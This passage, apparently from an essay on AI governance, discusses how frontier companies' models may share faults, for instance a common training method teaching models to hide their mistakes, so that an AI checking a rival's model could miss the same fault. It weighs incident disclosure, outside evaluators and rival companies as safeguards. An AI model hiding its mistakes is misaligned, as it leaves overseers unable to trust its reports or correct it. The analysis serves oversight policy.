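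Different companies' models are likely to share faults, because methods, researchers and even models' answers pass from one company to another. If a common method taught models to hide their mistakes, the fault could appear in several companies' models at about the same time. An AI that checked another company's model might have the same fault and miss it.

The best reply is that companies with similar models can also learn more from each other's failures. If the leader's model fails in a visible but limited way, rivals that use the same method know what to look for in their own. A company three months behind might even fix the fault before its model becomes as dangerous. This only works if companies report their failures, and Amodei proposes a law requiring them to disclose serious incidents publicly. It doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden until the AI is strong enough to do great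 harm.

Developers also make different choices about training, testing and release, so some of their faults will differ. Outside evaluators could look for faults that all the developers share, without relying on a rival's AI. Amodei wants every frontier company to give such evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees.

Rivals offer better protection against a company whose leaders try to abuse their power. OpenAI and Google have different owners and managers from Anthropic, and they would have their own reasons to resist such an attempt even if all three companies' models were nearly identical. But they would have to be willing to act. Google, for example, could refuse to supply Anthropic with chips, but only at a high cost to itself.
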